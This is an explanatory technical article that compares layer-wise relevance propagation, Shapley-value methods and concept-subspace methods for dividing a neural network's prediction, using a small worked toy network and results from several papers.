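# Layer-wise relevance propagation, Shapley values and concept subspaces: three ways to divide a neural network's prediction

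## What is divided when a prediction is explained, and what must add up?

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), Shapley-value methods such as SHAP, and concept-subspace methods each explain a single output of a trained neural network. They split one number that the network has computed, such as its score for the class "police van" on a particular photograph, into parts that add up to that number. LRP and SHAP usually assign the parts to features of the input, which for a photograph means pixels or patches of pixels. Concept-subspace methods assign them to patterns inside the network that a person may be able to name, such as livery or tyres.

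In *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff (2023) examined a photograph that a standard image classifier had labelled as a police van. Such a prediction can be explained by which pixels contributed to it or by which recognisable things did. The researchers found five concepts in the network's last hidden layer and used example images to interpret them as windows with livery, livery, blue lights, building and tyres. The remainder, which the five concepts did not capture, covered mainly the background. The two livery concepts contributed most of the score, and only the remainder lowered it.

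A map of relevant pixels can show where the evidence for a prediction is without showing what that evidence is. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) shows three faces that a network has sorted into age groups. The relevant pixels are around the eyes in all three, but the patterns behind the predictions differ: large irises for a child of 3 to 7, more visible white of the eye for an adult of 25 to 32, and heavy wrinkles and tear sacs for someone over 60.

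### A network small enough to work by hand

An image classifier is a chain of layers made of neurons. Each neuron computes one number, its activation, from the numbers in the layer before. Typically it takes a weighted sum and applies the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero. The activations of one hidden layer, listed in order, form its activation vector. The last layer produces one number per class, called a logit, and a further step turns the logits into probabilities. Explanation methods usually divide a logit, and Sarpong and Commey (2026) make this choice part of their definition of the problem in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*.

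One can split such a network at any hidden layer into a feature extractor h, which turns the input x into that layer's activation vector, and a head g, which turns this vector into the output. The whole model is then f(x) = g(h(x)).

Here is a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output. It has no biases (constants added to the weighted sums):

- a1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
- a2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
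- y = 2·a1 − a2

For the input x = (2, 1), the hidden activations are a1 = 3 and a2 = 1, and the output is y = 2·3 − 1 = 5. The head is linear with weight vector w = (2, −1), and the output is the dot product w·a, which is the sum of the products of matching entries.

### Dividing the 5

An attribution is a set of scores that divides one output among chosen parts of the model or its input. Each part's score is called its relevance. The hidden neurons are the easiest parts to score here, because the head only adds up their contributions. Neuron 1 gets 2·3 = 6 and neuron 2 gets −1. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) treats positive relevance as evidence for the class and negative relevance as evidence against it. The activations would make poor scores. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere,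 Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) points out that a ReLU never outputs a negative number, yet its effect on the prediction can be negative, as it is for neuron 2.

The same 5 can also be divided between the inputs. At x = (2, 1) both weighted sums are positive, so the ReLUs leave them unchanged and the network reduces to y = 2(x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2) = x1 + 3·x2. That gives x1 a relevance of 2 and x2 a relevance of 3. This formula applies only while both sums stay positive. Setting x1 to zero makes the second sum negative, so its ReLU outputs zero and the network outputs 2, where the formula would give 3. Shapley-value methods run the network on altered inputs like this one, while LRP works backwards through the weights and activations of the actual input, so their results can differ.

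Altering an input requires a decision about what "absent" means. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define an attribution relative to a baseline, a reference input that stands for the absence of the features. They argue that blaming a cause always involves an implicit comparison with the case where the cause is missing. For image classifiers their natural baseline is a black image. The scores should then satisfy

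sum of all relevances = f(x) − f(x′),

where x′ is the baseline. With x′ = (0, 0) the toy network outputs 0 and there are 5 units to divide. With x′ = (1, 1) it outputs 4, and only 1 unit is left. Nothing about the network or the prediction has changed.

This requirement is called completeness by Sundararajan and colleagues, conservation in the LRP literature, and efficiency in the Shapley literature. In LRP it holds at every layer, so the total relevance stays the same on the way back to the input. For example, it is 5 at the output, 6 − 1 at the hidden neurons, and 2 + 3 at the inputs. Other methods can also satisfy it at hidden layers. Integrated gradients accumulates gradients along a straight line from baseline to input. Dhamdhere and colleagues extended it from input features to hidden neurons and proved that the scores of any single hidden layer add up to f(x) − f(x′).

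Requiring the shares to add up to the output rules out very little on its own, as Bach and colleagues noted when they introduced LRP. We can adapt their counterexample by dividing the 5 between the two hidden neurons in proportion to the absolute values of their contributions, 6 and −1. Neuron 1 gets about 4.29 and neuron 2 about 0.71. The total is right, but neuron 2 appears to support an output that it lowered.

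### Directions and subspaces as concepts

The neuron scores 6 and −1 may not be concept scores, because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond strongly to several concepts that people see as unrelated. One proposed reason is superposition, the hypothesis that a layer encodes more features than it has neurons, so features share neurons. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, gives both polysemanticity and superposition as reasons to look at combinations of neurons instead of single ones.

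A direction is such a combination, written as a vector u of length 1 in a space with one axis per neuron. The activation vector a is a point in that space. The dot product u·a measures how far a reaches along u, and the projection (u·a)u is the part of a that lies along u. In the toy network, the direction of (1, 1), scaled to length 1, is u = (1, 1)/√2. The projection of a = (3, 1) onto u is (2, 2), and the remainder is (1, −1), which is perpendicular to u. Since the head is linear, it can be applied to each part separately. The projection gives 2·2 − 2 = 2 and the remainder gives 2·1 + 1 = 3, which again add up to 5.

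(These match the input scores, and not by accident. While both ReLUs are on, x1 moves the activations along (1, 1) and x2 moves them along (1, −1).)

A subspace generalises this to several dimensions. It contains every weighted sum of a few chosen vectors, just as the weighted sums of two non-parallel arrows on a tabletop cover the tabletop. Projecting the activation vector onto the subspace keeps the part that can be written as a weighted sum of the chosen vectors.

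The linear representation hypothesis holds that concepts correspond to directions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong version, on which all features are directions, from a weak one, on which some are. Counterexamples have refuted the strong version. For example, language models represent the days of the week on a circle, which needs at least two dimensions. Many cases support the weak version, but it is hard to refute, and whether a case supports it can depend on how one words the concept. In a network trained on moves in the board game Othello, linear classifiers reading the activations separated black discs from white with only 62–75% accuracy, but reached 99% when the categories were "mine" and "yours". *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes the hypothesis as a useful approximation in some settings rather than a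 general law, which seems about right.

Vielhaben and colleagues distinguish four definitions of a concept, from the most constrained to the most general. All four can divide the toy network's output:

| A concept is… | Choice in the toy hidden layer | Relevances |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a single neuron | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 6 and −1 |
| one of a set of orthogonal (mutually perpendicular) directions | (1, 1) and (1, −1) | 2 and 3 |
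| an arbitrary direction | (1, 0) and (1, 1) | 4 and 1 |
| a subspace of one or more dimensions | the whole plane | 5 |

For the row with arbitrary directions, the activation vector splits as (3, 1) = 2·(1, 0) + 1·(1, 1), and the head turns the two pieces into 4 and 1. The direction (1, 1) has a relevance of 1 here, but it had a relevance of 2 when it was paired with (1, −1). When the directions are perpendicular, the piece along each one is the activation vector's projection onto it, whatever the others are. Without that constraint, the piece depends on the whole set of directions, and so does the concept's relevance. The split is still unique as long as the directions are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others.

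Vielhaben and colleagues accept this drawback. They argue that a network has no mechanism that keeps its concepts perpendicular, and that related concepts, such as different parts of an animal, may well overlap. They also argue that linear structure is general enough for the last hidden layer, because the linear head after it can only use what is linearly separable. In *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022) allow several dimensions per concept but require all subspaces to be perpendicular to one another. For one image of the class "basketball", their four subspaces picked out the court, the outfits, the faces and the ball.

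More generality is not always better. In the extreme case, shown in the last row of the table, one concept takes up the entire layer and receives the entire 5, so the division explains nothing.

### Two properties called completeness

In work on concepts, "completeness" often has nothing to do with sums. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, use it for sufficiency: do the concepts retain enough information to recover what the model predicts? To measure this they reduce each input to its concept scores, which are dot products with the concept vectors, with small values cut to zero. A small network learns to turn those scores back into activations, and the original head makes a prediction from the result. The completeness score is

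(accuracy from concept scores − chance accuracy) / (accuracy of the full model − chance accuracy).

The score is 1 when the concepts lose nothing and 0 when they do no better than guessing. The paper's example is a model that computes whether an odd number of m features are present, where each feature is present independently with probability 1/2. All m features together score 1. Leaving out any one of them drops the score to 0, because the answer then depends on whether the missing feature is present.

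Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, distinguish attribution completeness from model completeness. Attribution completeness means that the scores plus the baseline value equal the output. Model completeness means that the concepts suffice to reproduce the model's outputs. They measure model completeness against those outputs, not the correct labels, so reproducing the model's mistakes also counts towards completeness.

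Neither property implies the other, and the toy network provides a counterexample in each direction. If the direction (1, 1) is the only named concept and the perpendicular remainder counts as a second part, their relevances for the input (2, 1) are 2 and 3. These sum to the output, 5, so the attribution is complete. But the concept alone gives only a1 + a2, which is 4 for both (2, 1) and (2, 0). The outputs for those inputs are 5 and 2, so no head could compute both from a1 + a2 alone.

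The two inputs can themselves be treated as the concepts, and together they suffice to reproduce the output. But if each input's score is how far the output falls when that input is set to zero, the scores don't add up to the output. The output is 5 with both inputs and 2 without either one of them, so each input scores 3 and the scores sum to 6.

Vielhaben and colleagues count the orthogonal complement, all the directions perpendicular to every discovered concept, as one more concept. With it included, the relevances sum to the logit (apart from the bias) whether the named concepts are good or bad. So they report a separate score, η, for how much of the class's weight vector the named concepts cover. In the police-van example, they chose the number of concepts so that η reached 0.5. When the score on Yeh and colleagues' measure is low, *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*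 (2022) recommends that users label more concepts, since the important one may still be missing.

### One prediction or a whole class

All the relevances so far are for a single input. If the input changes to (1, 2), the hidden activations become (3, 0), the output becomes 6, and the relevance of neuron 2 changes from −1 to 0. Scores of this kind are local, while a global score describes the model's behaviour over a whole dataset or class.

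The best-known global method for concepts is Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues introduced it in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) because someone with a heatmap for each of many cat pictures still has to judge by eye how much ears matter for cats in general. To test whether stripes matter for zebras, an analyst collects pictures of striped things and random pictures, and trains a linear classifier to separate their activations at a hidden layer. The concept activation vector is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the striped side. For each zebra picture, the analyst then computes the directional derivative, the rate at which the zebra logit rises as the activations move slightly along that vector. The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra pictures for which this rate is positive.

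Random pictures also yield a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the training, typically 500 times with different random sets, and keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5.

TCAV scores do not divide a prediction into shares. In the toy network, the logit rises at a rate of about 0.71 along (1, 1) and about 2.12 along (1, −1) for every input, because the head is linear. Both directions therefore get a TCAV score of 1, although the model is three times as sensitive to the second, and the sum of the two scores has no meaning here. *α-TCAV* (2026) notes that zero and negative rates both lead to a score of 0. A concept that the model ignores can therefore get the same score as one that counts against the class.

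The concept vector itself can also be unreliable. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) showed experimentally that concept vectors from support vector machines, a common type of linear classifier, can produce arbitrary TCAV scores. The direction that best separates two sets of activations may not be the one along which the concept varies. Yeh and colleagues also point out that ten concepts with high TCAV scores may still be far from sufficient to explain the predictions.

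Some global scores do add up, but to a total other than the logit for a single photograph. SAGE, which Sarpong and Commey describe as a global relative of SHAP, divides the model's predictive performance over a dataset among the input features. Yeh and colleagues' ConceptSHAP divides their completeness score among the concepts.

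## How does layer-wise relevance propagation score the inputs?

LRP works back from the output to the inputs one layer at a time, dividing each neuron's relevance among the neurons that feed into it. Bach and colleagues defined the method by constraints rather than a formula. A neuron's relevance must equal the sum of the shares it gets from the layer above, and the shares it gives to the layer below must add up to the same amount. Many rules satisfy these constraints, so LRP is a family of methods, which can give the inputs different scores for the same prediction.

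### The basic rule

Suppose neuron i has activation a_i and feeds neuron j through the weight w_ij. (The inputs count as the activations of the lowest layer.) The contribution of i to j is z_ij = a_i·w_ij, and z_j is the whole weighted sum that j computes, including any bias. The simplest rule, LRP-0, divides the relevance of j in proportion to the contributions:

R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / z_j)·R_j

The procedure needs one forward pass and one backward pass:

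1. Run the network on the input and store every activation.
2. Set the relevance of the output neuron to the output itself, f(x).
3. Use the rule to compute the relevances of the layer below, and repeat until the inputs have their scores.

The ReLU needs no separate rule, because relevance passes unchanged from a neuron's activation to its weighted sum. A neuron that outputs zero contributes nothing to the layer above, so it gets no relevance.

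In the toy network, the output neuron starts with a relevance of 5. Hidden neurons 1 and 2 contribute 6 and −1 to the output, so they receive those amounts as relevance. Neuron 1's value is 3, with 2 from x1 and 1 from x2, so x1 gets two thirds of the 6, or 4, and x2 gets the other 2. Neuron 2's value is 1, with 2 from x1 and −1 from x2, so x1 gets 2/1 of −1, which is −2, and x2 gets −1/1 of −1, which is +1. The totals are 2 for x1 and 3 for x2. The share x2 gets from neuron 2 is positive because x2 lowers the value of a neuron that reduces the output.

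To prove conservation, add up the relevances of the lower layer and swap the order of the two sums:

Σ_i R_i = Σ_i Σ_j (z_ij / z_j)·R_j = Σ_j R_j·(Σ_i z_ij) / z_j = Σ_j R_j

The last step holds because the contributions z_ij add up to z_j when there is no bias. Repeating the argument for every layer shows that the input relevances sum to f(x).

The last step fails when neuron j has a bias. Bach and colleagues showed that the lower layer then receives R_j·(1 − b_j/z_j) from the neuron, and the bias absorbs the rest. If neuron 1 of the toy network had a bias of 1, its activation would be 4 and the output would be 7. The inputs would still get 2 and 3, and the bias would absorb the remaining 2. With a bias of −1, the output would be 3, but the inputs would still get 5 in total. One can spread the difference over the inputs, or treat the bias as an extra neuron whose activation is always 1. Either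 choice restores the sum, but neither identifies which pixel the bias relates to.

### Rules for unstable and noisy scores

LRP-0 divides by z_j, which can be close to zero even when the contributions are large. If a neuron receives contributions of 10 and −9.9, z_j is 0.1, and the two inputs get 100 and −99 times the neuron's relevance. These shares still add up to the neuron's relevance, so checking for conservation doesn't reveal the problem.

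LRP-ε adds a small constant to the denominator, with the same sign as z_j:

R_i = Σ_j z_ij / (z_j + ε·sign(z_j))·R_j

With ε = 0.1, the shares in the example shrink to 50 and −49.5. They add up to 0.5 because the stabiliser has absorbed half of the relevance. Neurons with small sums lose the largest fraction of their relevance, and as ε grows very large, the stabiliser absorbs all the relevance.

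LRP-γ increases the weight of positive connections instead. Writing w⁺ for max(w, 0), it uses

R_i = Σ_j a_i·(w_ij + γ·w_ij⁺) / Σ_k a_k·(w_kj + γ·w_kj⁺)·R_j

For activations that are not negative, γ = 0.25 turns the contributions 10 and −9.9 into 12.5 and −9.9, and the shares into about 4.8 and −3.8. These shares add up to 1, so no relevance is lost. The rule reduces noise, but it favours evidence for the class over evidence against it.

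The αβ-rule handles contributions of each sign separately. With z_ij⁺ for the positive part of a contribution, z_ij⁻ for the size of its negative part, and z_j⁺ and z_j⁻ for their sums, it is

R_i = Σ_j (α·z_ij⁺ / z_j⁺ − β·z_ij⁻ / z_j⁻)·R_j, with α − β = 1

Positive and negative contributions can no longer cancel in a denominator, and the user decides how much the negative ones count. (Bach and colleagues wrote the rule with a plus sign and α + β = 1, so their β is the negative of the β used here.) Setting α = 1 and β = 0 drops the negative contributions, which gives what other papers call the z⁺-rule.

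These choices matter even for a network with two inputs:

| Rule | x1 | x2 | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LRP-0 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| LRP-ε, ε = 1 (large, to show the leak) | 1.67 | 1.67 | 3.33 |
| LRP-γ, γ = 0.25 | 2.56 | 2.44 | 5 |
| LRP-γ, γ = 1 | 3.03 | 1.97 | 5 |
| αβ-rule, α = 1, β = 0 | 3.33 | 1.67 | 5 |
| αβ-rule, α = 2, β = 1 | 3.33 | 11.67 | 15 |

With α = 1 and β = 0, neuron 2 gets no relevance because its contribution is negative. Neuron 1 gets all 5 units of relevance, which split 2 to 1 between the inputs, so their scores are 10/3 and 5/3. The input that LRP-0 ranks first comes second here, and raising γ from 0 to 0.25 is also enough to reverse the order.

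In the last row of the table, relevance is not conserved, and neither biases nor stabilisers are the cause. The condition α − β = 1 guarantees conservation only at neurons that receive both positive and negative contributions. Neuron 1 receives 2 and 1, both positive, so the rule doubles its relevance and subtracts nothing. Few neurons in a large network receive contributions of only one sign, so the problem is smaller there.

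Dropping negative contributions can give relevance to a feature on which the output does not depend, a problem Sarpong and Commey point out in some LRP rules. In y = ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2) − ReLU(x2), for example, x2 makes no difference to the output. At (1, 1) the output is 1, and the rule with α = 1, β = 0 gives half of it to x2 because it drops the negative third term. LRP-0 gives x2 zero. In practice, people often use different rules in different layers. Sarpong and Commey report that such mixtures follow the model's behaviour more closely than any single rule, but a mixture also has more settings to choose.

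### Why LRP-0 is gradient times input

Gradient times input, another simple attribution method, multiplies each input by the derivative of the output with respect to that input. At (2, 1) the toy network is y = x1 + 3·x2, so its gradient is (1, 3) and the scores are 2·1 = 2 and 1·3 = 3, the same as the LRP-0 scores.

The reason is easiest to see after dividing each relevance by the activation. Let c_i = R_i / a_i, which Chormai and colleagues call the context vector. For an active ReLU neuron without a bias or with one, z_j = a_j, so LRP-0 becomes

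c_i = Σ_j w_ij·c_j, summed over the active neurons j

This is the chain rule for a ReLU network. A small change in a_i changes each active neuron above it by w_ij times as much, and doesn't change the inactive ones. Both calculations also start from 1, since f(x)/f(x) = 1 and the derivative of the output with respect to itself is 1. So c is the gradient at every layer. In the toy network it is (2, −1) at the hidden layer and (1, 3) at the inputs.

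This equality still holds with biases, as long as they keep their own share of the relevance, but the input scores then generally don't add up to the output. Without biases, a ReLU network is linear along the straight line from zero to the input, so the gradient-times-input scores add up exactly to the output.

Bach and colleagues distinguished LRP from methods that use derivatives at the input, arguing that these derivatives have no direct relationship to the prediction's value. On ReLU networks, however, LRP-0 differs from the gradient only by multiplying it by the input, so it shares the gradient's faults. Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, attribute the noise of gradient times input in deep models to gradient shattering, where small changes in the input change the gradient erratically. The other LRP rules are attempts to avoid this problem.

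### The deep Taylor justification

Taylor expansion gives one reason to assign relevance according to the contributions. It approximates a function near a reference point by a linear function. Each term of the linear function belongs to a single input, so the terms can serve as relevances.

Bach and colleagues first considered expanding the whole network around a root point, an input close to x at which the output is zero, but such points are hard to find. A local search can end at an image that looks the same as the original to a person, so the differences between the two explain nothing. A search along a straight line towards the nearest image of another class tends to pass through images unlike any real photograph.

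Deep Taylor decomposition (Montavon et al., 2017) expands each neuron separately. These functions are much simpler than the whole network, and their root points are easy to write down. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) gives the shortest version. It expands a linear layer around the zero vector and assumes that a neuron's relevance is proportional to its value. The terms of the expansion are then the contributions z_ij, and the result is LRP-ε.

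A neuron has many root points, and the choice of root point changes how the expansion divides the neuron's output between the inputs. Neuron 2 of the toy network, a2 = x1 − x2, equals 1 at the input (2, 1) and zero at (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). Expanding around (0, 0) gives 2 to x1 and −1 to x2, as LRP-0 does. Expanding around (1, 1) gives 1 to x1 and 0 to x2, as the αβ-rule does with β = 0. Expanding around (2, 2) gives 0 to x1 and 1 to x2, so x2 gets all the credit even though it lowers the neuron's output. All three expansions are exact because the neuron is linear here, so an expansion can justify a rule only if there is also an argument for its root point.

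Montavon and colleagues' choices led to the rule with α = 1 and β = 0. According to *Playing the Network Backward* (2026), they left the general αβ-rule as an open problem. For operations that aren't piecewise linear, there is also an approximation error. Achtibat and colleagues include this error in the bias term, where it absorbs relevance as an ordinary bias does. They also treat the reference point as a constant to simplify the equations.

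### Skip connections

The proof of conservation applies to weighted sums. Newer architectures also contain other operations, and researchers must decide how to divide relevance for each one.

A ResNet, a widely used type of image classifier, is the mildest case. It adds the input of a block of layers to the block's output, so two paths meet in one sum. Call their values h_s for the skip connection and h_m for the block. Otsuki, Iida and colleagues (2024), in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet*, divide the relevance R of each element by size:

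R_s = R·|h_s| / (|h_s| + |h_m|) and R_m = R·|h_m| / (|h_s| + |h_m|)

The two parts add up to R by construction. On 100 photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection, the relevances matched the predicted probability at all three layers the researchers checked.

Their main test plots the class probability as the most relevant pixels are added to an empty image, and again as the same pixels are removed from the full image. The score is the area under the first curve minus the area under the second. On 1,000 ImageNet images, the new method scored 54.5, plain LRP scored 1.1, and Grad-CAM, which makes coarse maps from a late layer and its gradients, scored 37.1.

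Most of the lead over Grad-CAM seems to come from rounding the finished map to a few levels, rather than from how relevance is split. Otsuki and colleagues round the map to stop relevance from concentrating in irrelevant spots. In one variant of the method, rounding alone raised the score from 37.6 to 51.0. Replacing an even split with a split according to size raised it only from 51.7 to 54.5. Rounding also changes the sum of the relevance values, so the highest-scoring map does not conserve relevance.

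Dividing by absolute size also has the flaw that Bach and colleagues warned of: a path that lowers the sum appears to raise it.

### Attention and normalisation

Transformers, the architecture of most language models and many image classifiers, split the input into tokens, which are pieces of words or patches of an image. For each token, an attention layer computes a weighted sum of the other tokens' value vectors. To get the weights, the layer compares vectors called queries and keys to score each pair of tokens, then applies the softmax function, which turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Both the weights and the values depend on the input, so the layer multiplies two computed quantities. Between attention layers, layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a token's activations and divides by their standard deviation.

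Gradient times input gives scores that don't add up to the output for either multiplication or normalisation. For the product 3·2 = 6, it gives 6 to each factor, or 12 in total. For the ratio x1/(x1 + x2) at (2, 1), the output is 2/3, but the scores are 2/9 and −2/9, which sum to zero. This happens for any function whose output stays the same when all its inputs are multiplied by the same positive factor, because the sum of the scores is the rate at which the output changes under that scaling.

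Conservative propagation, which Ali and colleagues proposed in 2022, treats the attention weights and the normalisation's divisor as constants during the backward pass. The remaining computation is linear, so the usual proof applies. The drawback is that the method takes the attention pattern as given, so a word gets no credit for directing attention to another word.

AttnLRP, the method of Achtibat and colleagues, continues through the attention weights. For a matrix product it gives half of the relevance to each factor, which removes the double counting. For softmax it uses a Taylor expansion at the actual input. If softmax turns the scores x_i into the weights s_i, and the weights have relevances R′_i, then

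R_i = x_i·(R′_i − s_i·Σ_j R′_j)

This rule doesn't conserve relevance among the scores. Softmax gives equal weights when all scores are zero, so part of its output doesn't come from the scores, and the bias term absorbs that part. In *HiLRP*, Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026) found that AttnLRP's softmax rule retained 0.29 of the relevance, while the conservative rule retained 0.82. They conclude that AttnLRP produces a sharpened heuristic rather than a decomposition of the logit. Counting the bias as a separate part would restore the full sum, but the pixels alone would still account for less than a third of it.

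Retaining less relevance did not make the ranking of pixels worse. *Playing the Network Backward* includes a removal test on 565 images with a standard vision transformer, where a lower score means the output falls faster. When the test removed up to 20% of the image, AttnLRP had the best score at 6.43, compared with 6.64 for LRP-γ, 6.97 for an αβ-rule that held the attention weights constant, and 8.08 for the plain gradient. The αβ-rule also differed from AttnLRP in its other layers. In Nishankar and colleagues' experiments on a similar model, the softmax rule also located objects better than the conservative rule, although its conservation error was more than twice as large.

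### Positions

A transformer treats its tokens as an unordered set unless something marks their order. Many models add a position vector P_i to the token's content vector E_i and pass the sum to the first layer. In *Revisiting LRP*, Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) pointed out that earlier versions of LRP for transformers gave positions no relevance. They proved that this violates conservation when positions enter at the input. As with a bias, the sum has two parts and only one of them gets a score.

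Their repair treats each token as a pair of content and position. For added vectors, the position's share of the relevance R(z_i) of the sum is

R(P_i) = P_i / (P_i + E_i + ε)·R(z_i)

The same rule also covers positional encodings made of fixed sines and cosines. Rotary encodings, which the Llama language models use, need a different rule because they rotate the queries and keys in every layer. The rotation matrix counts as an input and receives half of its relevance from the queries and half from the keys.

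The method scored 0.796 on a Llama 2 model fine-tuned to classify film reviews, compared with 0.779 for AttnLRP. The score is the area under the activation curve, a perturbation measure where higher is better. Positions alone scored 0.771, so they seem to hold much of the same information. The gain for next-word prediction with Llama 3 was tiny, from 0.559 to 0.562.

When the image test masked the least relevant patches first, the predictions of three vision transformers held up better than under AttnLRP, by an average of 3.97 points for the predicted class. When it masked the most relevant patches first, AttnLRP did better in half of the comparisons, by up to 1.2 points.

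In the last step, Bakish and colleagues get one score per token by adding up the positive relevances and discarding the negative ones. This keeps negative values from later layers from outweighing the relevance of the positions, and it helped in their tests. But the scores that a user sees no longer add up to the output, which is the problem the method was meant to fix.

### One implementation for many architectures

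Most LRP software attaches rules to whole modules, such as an attention layer, so every new type of module needs new code. DynamicLRP, which Lee and Millan Arias released in December 2025, attaches rules to elementary operations such as addition and matrix multiplication. Deep-learning libraries already keep a graph of these operations to compute gradients, and DynamicLRP follows this graph backwards.

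To divide relevance between the terms of a sum a + b, LRP needs the values of a and b. The library doesn't store them in the graph, because the derivative of a + b is 1 with respect to either term. DynamicLRP leaves a placeholder, called a promise, and continues through the graph until it finds stored values from which it can recompute a and b. It then fills in the missing relevances for the steps in between.

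The program's rules for 47 operations covered 99.92% of 31,465 graph nodes in 15 architectures. The architectures included Mamba, which processes sequences without attention, and the speech model Whisper. On a perturbation test with the image classifier VGG, the program scored 1.77, compared with 1.69 for an existing specialised implementation. On the SQuADv2 question-answering dataset, the top-scoring token was correct in 93.70% of cases with RoBERTa-large and 95.06% with Flan-T5-large.

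Coverage means that a rule exists for an operation, not that the rule is a good one. For addition, Lee and Millan Arias suggest splitting relevance in proportion to absolute size, which has the same problem with signs as the split for ResNets.

Nishankar and colleagues give a more worrying example of a method that runs without raising an error. They studied vision transformers that merge neighbouring patches as the network gets deeper. AttnLRP has no rules for some of the operations in these models, and a straightforward extension uses plain gradients for them. On four of five models, unhandled normalisation layers made the input relevances sum to zero. On the fifth, they summed to 3.08 times the logit. The maps still looked fine. Their highest-scoring pixel fell inside the object for 80% to 98% of the images, since a map can sum to zero and still have its peak in the right place.

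HiLRP sorts operations into four types: linear maps; products of two computed quantities; normalisations and gates; and rearrangements. Each type has one rule that conserves relevance, so any network built only from these types conserves it too. In high-precision tests, the individual rules conserved relevance almost perfectly at the level of tokens. Much of it was still lost between tokens and pixels, and the pixel scores summed to between 0.13 and 0.77 of the logit, depending on the model. At the low end, the scores leave most of the logit unaccounted for, so it is hard to call them a division of it.

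### The backward pass as a game

*Playing the Network Backward* interprets the general αβ-rule, which deep Taylor decomposition had left uninterpreted. It describes the backward pass as a game between two players who move from the output towards the inputs. Each neuron corresponds to several positions in the game. From each position, play continues along either the positive or the negative weights, and a negative weight passes the turn to the opponent. The player whose turn it is then picks the next neuron.

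Players prefer neurons with large contributions, but the game also rewards them for choosing at random. A temperature τ sets the size of this reward. At τ = 1, in equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy, the probability of moving to neuron i is proportional to its contribution. The αβ-rule divides relevance among contributions of one sign in the same way. A neuron's relevance is f(x) times the difference between the weighted frequencies with which play passes through it on one player's turn and on the other's. The parameters α and β weight the positive and negative routes. A stabiliser ε corresponds to an option to leave the game early.

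For α = 1 and β = 0, only positive routes count. In the toy network, play must then go from the output to neuron 1, and from there to x1 with probability 2/3 or to x2 with probability 1/3. Multiplying these probabilities by the output of 5 gives 10/3 and 5/3 again. Lowering τ to 0.5 squares the contributions before comparing them, so the odds of reaching x1 rather than x2 become 4 to 1 and the scores become 4 and 1, which still sum to 5.

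A related game, in which players decide only whether to stop or continue, yields the gradient. The framework thus describes two methods that had seemed unrelated, and changing the game can produce new rules. One such variant uses a low temperature and a penalty for uncertain attention scores. On the 565 images mentioned above, it placed 0.711 of its relevance inside the outlines people had drawn around the object, compared with 0.644 for both AttnLRP and LRP-γ and 0.509 for the unmodified αβ-rule. However, its sharper maps were less accurate than AttnLRP's at identifying what the model had used, scoring 7.48 in the removal test against 6.43 (lower is better).

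According to the paper, its theorems are exact for ReLU networks, but for attention only if the attention pattern is held constant. They show that the αβ-rule can be represented as a game, but a network's architecture does not determine that this game is the right one.

Shapley values also come from game theory, but from a cooperative game in which the input features are the players and a coalition's payoff is the model's output when only those features are present. In the backward game, two opponents move through the activations of a single run, and the inputs are places where the game ends. None of their moves depends on what the toy network would output if x1 were zero.

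## How do Shapley-value methods score the inputs?

In 1953 the game theorist Lloyd Shapley published a rule for dividing a payoff among people who earned it together. Dividing it is difficult because the amount each person adds depends on who is already there. Suppose Ann and Bob each own a right-hand glove, Cat owns a left-hand glove, and a pair sells for 1. Cat adds nothing on her own, but she adds 1 if Ann or Bob is already there. Ann adds 1 if only Cat is there, and nothing if Bob is there too.

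In general there is a set N of n players and a value function v, where v(S) is the payoff that a coalition S of players could earn by itself. The empty coalition earns nothing. Under Shapley's rule the players arrive one at a time, and each gets the amount by which their arrival raises the payoff. The Shapley value φ_i of player i is the average of this amount over all n! orders of arrival:

φ_i = (1/n!)·Σ [v(P_i ∪ {i}) − v(P_i)], summed over all orders

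Here P_i is the set of players who arrive before i. Cat adds 1 unless she arrives first, which happens in a third of the orders, so she gets 2/3. Ann adds 1 only in the order Cat, Ann, Bob, so she gets 1/6. Bob also gets 1/6.

Many orders put the same players before i. For a given coalition S there are |S|!·(n − |S| − 1)! of them, because the members of S can arrive in any order and so can the players who come after i. Grouping the orders by S gives the more common form of the formula:

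φ_i = Σ_S [|S|!·(n − |S| − 1)! / n!]·[v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)], summed over all coalitions S without i

### The axioms

Shapley's rule is the only one that satisfies four axioms:

- **Efficiency:** the shares add up to v(N), the payoff of all the players together.
- **Symmetry:** two players who would add the same amount to every coalition get equal shares.
- **Null player:** a player who adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing.
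- **Additivity:** if the payoffs of two games are added together, each player's share is the sum of their shares in the two games.

To prove efficiency, we first consider a single order and number the players as they arrive. Their contributions are v({1}) − v(∅), then v({1, 2}) − v({1}), and so on up to v(N) − v({1, …, n − 1}). Each intermediate payoff appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the contributions sum to v(N) − v(∅) = v(N). This holds for every order, so the players' average contributions also sum to v(N).

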